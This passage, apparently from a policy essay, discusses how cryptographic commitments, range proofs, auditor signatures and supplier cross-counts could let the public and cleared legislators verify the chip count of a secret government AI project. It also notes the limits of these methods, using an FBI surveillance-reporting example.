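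Their proofs also need a one-time setup, and anyone who learned its secret random values could prove false statements. They suggest that several institutions do the setup together, so that one honest participant is enough to keep those values secret. For a secret state project, at least one of the institutions should be outside the government's control.

### What the proof leaves out

A range proof shows only that the number someone entered falls within a band. A government with 340,000 chips can commit to 90,000 and produce a valid proof that the number lies in the 10,000–99,999 band. The FBI could have proved that 5,518 was between 1,000 and 9,999, even though its count left out the untracked searches. Frankle and colleagues acknowledge that technology alone can't make the entries in a ledger match real events.

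The design makes lying riskier because several parties see the same event. If the police send a company one request and record another, the company can tell the judge. If the police and the company collude, the last safeguard is a judge who demands the ledger entries when the police use the data in court. That safeguard is weak for FISA, because much of the data may never reach a public trial. An AI project whose chips, records and staff all belonged to one government would not have it at all.

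Commitments are more useful when an auditor signs them. An auditor could count the chips, check that the commitment contains that count, and sign the commitment. The public could then verify that the signed number falls within the band, and legislators with clearance could verify that it matches the exact figure they received. The government couldn't substitute a different number when it declassified the count years later. But the government should prove only one band for each number, because overlapping bands would narrow the range, as they do in ordinary reports.

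Suppliers could provide a second count of the project's chips, much as companies do in the surveillance system. Each chipmaker would commit to the number of chips it had delivered, and the project would prove that its own total equaled the sum of those numbers, minus the chips it had retired. The project could then hide a delivery only if the supplier helped. The check would still miss chips that the government had bought through intermediaries, and the owners of rented chips would need to provide separate records.
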